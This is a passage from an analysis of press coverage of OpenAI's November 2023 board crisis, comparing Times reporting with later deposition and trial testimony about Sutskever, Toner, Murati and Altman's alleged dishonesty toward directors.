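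The updates introduced a small error. Monday's explainer originally gave the number of signatures "by Monday morning" as 550. After Altman's return, The New York Times changed the number to "almost all" but not the time, which wrongly implied that nearly everyone had signed by that morning. The December reconstruction makes the same mistake, with more than 700 signatures "that morning". Brockman later recalled that about 95 percent signed, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. That would be a little over 730 people, a reasonable approximation from memory.

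The wording of the threat changed too. On Monday Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote that employees "may leave". In the Times's report of the deal two days later, which appears in San Jose Inside's *Sam Altman Is Reinstated as OpenAI’s Chief Executive*, they "would walk out", and in the explainer printed below it they "might quit". "May" is the safer word, since nobody found out how many would have left. Signing carried little risk, especially once most colleagues had done it, and some of the late signers probably wanted to avoid standing out.

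### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever's signature surprised people most. Three people familiar with the matter told the Times on Monday that he had signed, and he confirmed on X that he had changed his mind, writing, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Altman reposted the message with three red hearts.

Mickle and colleagues reported that Sutskever was among the few who came to Shear's meeting the night before. In the lobby, Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, approached him in tears, tugged his arm and begged him to reconsider, but he "stood stone-faced". He had officiated at the couple's wedding in that office in 2019. The reporters do not attribute his reversal to her plea.

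A 2025 account gives another reason for Sutskever's reversal. His resolve "immediately started to crack" as OpenAI seemed about to fall apart, and he pleaded with his fellow directors to reconsider, according to a summary on Slashdot. His testimony in May 2026 makes this easier to believe. He said that he felt "a great deal of ownership" over OpenAI and had raised his concerns about Altman because he feared that the company could be "destroyed", according to CNBC's report as summarized in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He could have changed sides for the same reason he voted to fire Altman, to protect OpenAI, once the firing itself endangered the company.

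On Tuesday night Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, told the Times that Sutskever had been "working tirelessly for days" to bring Altman back. That overstates it, since Sutskever had signed the memo defending the firing as late as Sunday night. He may have been wavering in private by then, but his public support for Altman was less than two days old.

Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mickle and colleagues left this out of their December account, although it helps explain why the directors had so few options by Tuesday. They had lost one of their four votes, and neither of the interim chiefs they had appointed would support the firing.

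### The deal

D'Angelo and Altman broke the impasse by talking on Tuesday. D'Angelo suggested Lawrence Summers, the former Treasury secretary, and Altman "liked the idea", Mickle and colleagues wrote. D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others then questioned Summers about AI and management. With Summers on the board, Altman gave up his demand for a seat and accepted an investigation.

Altman sounded less pleased in his messages to Microsoft that day. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He may have been complaining about the terms as a whole rather than about Summers, but the phrase "liked the idea" makes the agreement sound friendlier than it was.

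The same messages show that Microsoft's executives were screening candidates. Jones reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (2023) that Nadella had said on Monday that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance had to change. On Tuesday he and Scott turned down Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Scott gave her a "strong, strong no", according to the unredacted texts that GeekWire reported during the trial. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman's side had suggested Greene on Sunday, so Microsoft was vetoing Altman's candidates as well as the board's.

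The Times article by Mickle and colleagues included Nadella's conversation with Summers but none of this vetting, probably the biggest gap in its account of the deal. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, GeekWire reported. The board was formally free to do so, but it was negotiating with someone who was clearing names with Microsoft first. Still, Microsoft did not choose the new board. D'Angelo was already a director, the old board had suggested Taylor, and D'Angelo had proposed Summers, whom Smith opposed. One of Nadella's own suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, did not join until the following March.

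OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" at 10:01 p.m. on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Summers and Taylor joined, Taylor as chairman. An independent investigation would examine Altman's leadership and the firing, and Microsoft would eventually get a nonvoting observer. OpenAI called this an "initial" board, and Altman was back on it by March 2024.

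The Times's report of the deal explains why one of the old directors stayed. According to a person close to their deliberations, the independent directors thought the board needed a fresh start but worried that if they all left, people would conclude they had been wrong to fire Altman. Another source told the paper that the general framework had been in place by late Sunday. That timing is hard to reconcile with the December account, in which the two sides were still arguing on Sunday over Altman's seat and the investigation, or with Murati's "very bad". The December version fits the texts better.

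Kevin Roose, who co-wrote the report of the deal, also published a column on November 22 about the outcome. The column is commentary and a poor source for what happened in the talks.

### The press campaign for Altman

In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the gathering at Altman's house as an organized effort with lawyers and a communications consultant, Chris Lehane, who encouraged Altman to be active on social media. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive and a friend of Altman's, sent a journalist negative information about the board. The Times had reported in December 2023 that Chesky urged Altman to fight back and that supporters were lobbying through social media, but it did not report that any of them was giving material to the press.

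There is no evidence that the journalist worked for the Times, but the episode suggests that any reporter on the story was likely to hear more from Altman's side that weekend. Dozens of people on his side had reason to contact reporters, while the four directors' lawyer had told them to say little. Microsoft was also working out its own account. On Sunday morning Scott emailed Frank X. Shaw, the company's communications chief, his "best understanding" of the firing, which was that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam", according to *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). The Times had published an explanation centered on Sutskever the day before, so Scott's account may have come partly from the press.

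This imbalance probably did little harm to the reporting on the talks, because Altman's allies knew the facts and later documents largely support their accounts. It was a bigger problem for the reporting on why the board had acted. A quarrel over how fast to build AI was much less damaging to Altman than a finding that he had misled his directors, and few people who could argue for the second explanation were talking.

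By Tuesday at least one person close to the board was speaking to the Times, and its report on the deal included the directors' demands. Altman was still easier to reach than the directors. Late that night, while employees celebrated in the office, he phoned a Times reporter to say, "I hope you have a lovely Thanksgiving."

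## The Toner paper and the complaints about Altman's honesty, November 2023 to March 2024

The Toner paper is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI, and most of it has nothing to do with OpenAI. Its central idea is the "costly signal", a statement or action that the sender will lose something by backing down from. According to the summary on the website of CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner worked, the paper has three case studies, on military AI, "democratic AI", and companies that build large language models.

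The last case study compares OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a "system card", a document on the model's risks. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a comparable one. Toner and her co-authors judged that the delay made Anthropic's safety promises more believable because the company had given up possible revenue. They wrote that Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

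The criticism in that sentence is that the release of ChatGPT set off a rush, which is milder than accusing OpenAI itself of cutting corners. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* similarly describes the paper's complaint as being about hype and a possible "race to the bottom" in safety. Still, Altman had some reason to mind that an OpenAI director had put her name to a paper that praised a rival at OpenAI's expense.

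### Altman's email and the empty seats

The Times first reported the quarrel over the paper on November 21. Metz, Mickle and Isaac had seen an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. He called the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over the data it used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the piece as an academic paper. In a blog post with the same headline as the Times article, the programmer Simon Willison called the article the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation" for the firing.

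Altman's worry about the FTC was reasonable. A person familiar with the matter explained in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) that regulators who saw a director criticize her own company might conclude that it had deeper problems.

The email is good evidence of what Altman told his colleagues, but weaker evidence of what he had told Toner. In the December reconstruction, Mickle and colleagues reported that he had called her and said the paper "could cause problems", that she had offered to write an apology to the board, and that he had accepted. He emailed the executives about a reprimand only later. Unless the call was harsher than the reporters' sources remembered, his email exaggerated how harsh it had been.

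Metz and his co-authors also reported, citing only one anonymous person involved in the conversations, that senior leaders including Sutskever had discussed removing Toner from the board. Sutskever confirmed this in a deposition on October 1, 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had discussed the idea with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point". He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper.

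The November article was also the first in the Times to describe the deadlock over the board's three vacancies. Two people familiar with the board's deliberations said the directors had vetted four candidates for one seat and could not agree on any of them. The reporters wrote that the stalemate hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors.

Sutskever's deposition suggests that the vacancies mattered more than that. He said he had been waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that the departures of 2023 had created one. He said removing Altman was not feasible before then.

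This also helps explain why talk of removing Toner could have alarmed the other directors. Replacing her with someone friendly to Altman would have ended his opponents' majority. None of them has said under oath that this determined the timing, but anyone who wanted Altman out had reason to act before Toner could be replaced.

### What Altman allegedly said about McCauley

The reporters interviewed more than 25 people for the December reconstruction. Their most important new claim was that Altman, while trying to remove Toner, called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. They attributed this to "people with knowledge of the conversations". When directors asked McCauley about it, she said it was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

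The spokesperson did not say what Altman remembered telling them. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that, according to one person, Altman had quoted McCauley as saying, "Helen's obviously got to go." Bloomberg's sources also said that during the talks over his return, Altman had offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The offer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's denial, and it is the best evidence from 2023 that something like the alleged conversations took place. It isn't quite an admission, though, because he was bargaining for his job.

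The directors were wary of the offer. One person told Bloomberg that an apology for one incident could make that incident sound like the only reason for the firing, and the directors thought the problems went deeper.

On this account, the paper started the episode, but the directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty. Altman was entitled to dislike the paper and to argue that Toner should leave the board. But if he told another director that McCauley had already agreed, when she hadn't, he was giving false information to people whose job was to supervise him. OpenAI's directors elected and removed one another, so each of them needed to know the others' actual views.

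A more innocent possibility is that McCauley said something lukewarm about Toner and Altman heard it, or chose to hear it, as agreement. The directors were less inclined to believe this because they had other complaints about Altman. Three people told Mickle and colleagues that the board worried he was not sharing all his plans for an AI chip project, which he had discussed with investors in the Middle East in September. Two people said Sutskever believed that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to OpenAI's executives.

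### How other outlets told it

The New Yorker reported the same lobbying against Toner, citing a person familiar with the board's discussions who said Altman had played directors off against each other for years. A person familiar with Altman's view conceded that Altman had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. Time's sources said the episode was typical of how Altman treated the directors but had not prompted the firing.

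The Washington Post put more weight on complaints from inside the company. It reported that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn, and that their complaints were a major factor in the firing. Mickle and colleagues mentioned in one sentence that other employees had complained to the board about Altman's behavior, and they did not identify their source.

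In December 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever had recommended firing Altman to some of his fellow directors in early October, citing about 20 examples of Altman misleading OpenAI's executives. Time dated the quarrel over Toner's paper to late October. If both dates are right, Sutskever recommended firing Altman before Altman tried to have Toner removed.

These reports agree well, but they are not fully independent. Only a few people knew what the directors had discussed, and several of the outlets probably spoke to the same ones.

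Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, analyzed the December reconstruction in detail soon after it came out. He argued that if Altman had misrepresented McCauley, the directors were right to fire him and should have said why. He also noted that in their call with OpenAI's executives on the Friday, the directors said Altman had "lied", a stronger word than they had used in public.

Mowshowitz thought the article contradicted itself about Altman's response to the firing. Near the top, Altman declares war on the board "within hours". Further down, he considers a start-up until Brian Chesky and the investor Ron Conway urge him to fight. Mowshowitz believed the first version and thought Altman's friends were behind the second. But Chesky spoke to Altman on the day of the firing, so Altman could have hesitated, listened to his friends and still decided to fight within hours. Mowshowitz was not a neutral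 reader. He called Metz "infamous" and wrote that he had talked to a Times reporter who was not on the byline.

### Two claims that brought denials

In November, Metz and his co-authors reported a precedent for Sutskever's frustration. Three people familiar with the attempt told them that in 2021 a senior scientist who left to found Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board, with other researchers, to try to push Altman out. Anthropic denied this, saying its founders had made "no attempt to 'oust' Sam Altman" when they left.

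Sutskever's deposition only partly supports the claim. In the dossier he compiled on Altman, he wrote that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. This is evidence of a fight over who should lead the company, but the target was Brockman, not Altman. The Times's sources may have known of a separate approach to the board, or they may have remembered an old quarrel as a plot against Altman. Three sources support the claim, but it has been flatly denied, so it remains unproven.

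Sutskever also said in the deposition that, on the weekend after the firing, the remaining directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Neither Times article mentions these talks. He opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the directors. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that he could not name.

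Those talks are poor evidence of why the directors fired Altman, though his defenders could reasonably connect them with a paper that praised Anthropic. The talks began only after the directors had fired him and his supporters had threatened to walk out, when the directors badly needed someone to run the company.

The other disputed claim is that Sutskever threatened to quit after Jakub Pachocki's promotion, which Sutskever's lawyer denied. Two people told Mickle and colleagues that Sutskever had talked of leaving and that the directors took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since Sutskever could have said he might leave without considering it a threat.

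In the dossier, Sutskever also complained about the promotion, but he listed it as an example of Altman's dishonesty. He said in the deposition that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Hurt pride may well have made Sutskever more inclined to see the conflicting statements as a lie.

### Murati's part

On March 7, 2024, the day before OpenAI published the results of the WilmerHale review, the Times reported that Murati had played a "pivotal role" in the firing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), the Times's sources said she had sent Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. In her account, Altman won colleagues over to his decisions and undermined people who challenged him or took too long to decide. The directors feared she and Sutskever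 would leave. Some also objected that Altman legally owned OpenAI's startup fund, which OpenAI called a temporary arrangement.

Murati responded that former directors had given the Times the story to make her a scapegoat. She said that the board had asked for her feedback, that she had told it only what she had already told Altman, and that she had never supported its actions. She wrote to colleagues, "I fought the actions aggressively and we all worked to bring Sam back."

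In her reply, she agreed that she had criticized Altman to his face and repeated the criticism to the board. She disputed who had started the conversation with the board and whether she wanted him removed.

The sworn evidence makes Murati's role look larger than the Times had reported. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his dossier came from her. Its claims about Altman leaving Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, and Brockman leaving the payments company Stripe also came from her. At the trial, Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). It is hard to see her as merely answering the board's questions, although she could have discussed the removal without favoring it, and she helped bring Altman back once the company was in danger.

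In the December reconstruction, Mickle and colleagues wrote that when Nadella called Murati about the board's reasoning, she "didn't have answers", citing three people with knowledge of the call. That may be an accurate report of what Nadella heard, but Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and had known about the firing since the night before. She may not have known which complaint had persuaded the directors, or she may not have wanted to discuss it with OpenAI's largest investor. Readers in December could not tell that she knew more than she told Nadella.

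### Sutskever's dossier

Sutskever sent the 52-page dossier only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said he did not send it to Altman because Altman would "just find a way" to make the discussions about him disappear. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

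Sutskever compiled the dossier at the independent directors' request. He had already been talking to them about Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. His lawyer had told the Times in March 2024 that Sutskever had not approached the board about Altman. Toner testified that Sutskever coming to her with his concerns was a starting point for the decision to fire Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The lawyer's denial could be true of the dossier, but it doesn't fit Toner's account of how the discussions began.

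Toner's testimony also corrects the November article, in which Sutskever "did the unexpected" and sided with directors who wanted Altman out. Bloomberg came closer in December 2023, when it reported that Sutskever had appealed to the board and won over some directors, including Toner. By his own account, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though his change of side may have looked sudden to people who knew only that he had discussed removing Toner.

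Reports of the trial are unclear about how long he worked on the evidence. Reuters reported that he spent about a year gathering it, and also that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In the deposition he claimed only the second, and he rejected the word "planning" because for most of that time there was nothing feasible to plan. A year of growing conviction, followed by a shorter period of collecting screenshots, fits his deposition better than a year-long investigation.

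Sutskever did not investigate carefully for the dossier. He relied heavily on what Murati told him and did not check it with others she mentioned, including Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the dossier that the directors talk to several other employees, but he recalled no discussion of doing so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

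OpenAI's lawyer made good use of these gaps. In one section of the dossier, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by the company's internal safety board. Sutskever conceded that he had known about this only secondhand and still did not know whether the model had gone through that review. Murati has since testified firsthand about a lie of this kind. Her testimony makes the accusation stronger now than when the directors acted on it, but it doesn't excuse their failure to check.

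### What the witnesses said about the reasons

No witness testified that the Toner paper caused the firing. Toner said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. One of her examples was a year older than the paper. In a video deposition that the Daily Journal reported, she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and added, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

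Toner had an obvious reason to play down a quarrel about her own paper, so Sutskever's vote is better evidence of how much it mattered. He disliked the paper, thought it was close to improper and had at one point supported removing her from the board. He still voted with her against Altman, so he wasn't acting to defend what she had written. The attempt to remove her could still have influenced the other directors, because of what they believed Altman had said about McCauley.

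Sutskever also had less to gain from attacking Altman's honesty than the other witnesses might have had, because he held a large stake in OpenAI. He testified that the stake was worth about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he has since founded a competing company, so he is not disinterested.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman in court that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had each testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. Sworn testimony from four former colleagues is considerably better evidence than a newspaper's unnamed sources. But Sutskever learned much of what he knew from Murati, and Toner learned some of what she knew from Sutskever, so the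 four are not independent witnesses to the same events.

At the trial, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching the nonprofit's charitable trust, and his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty, as Swift (2026) described in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*. A verdict on those claims could not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because a jury could find for either side whether or not it believed the former directors.
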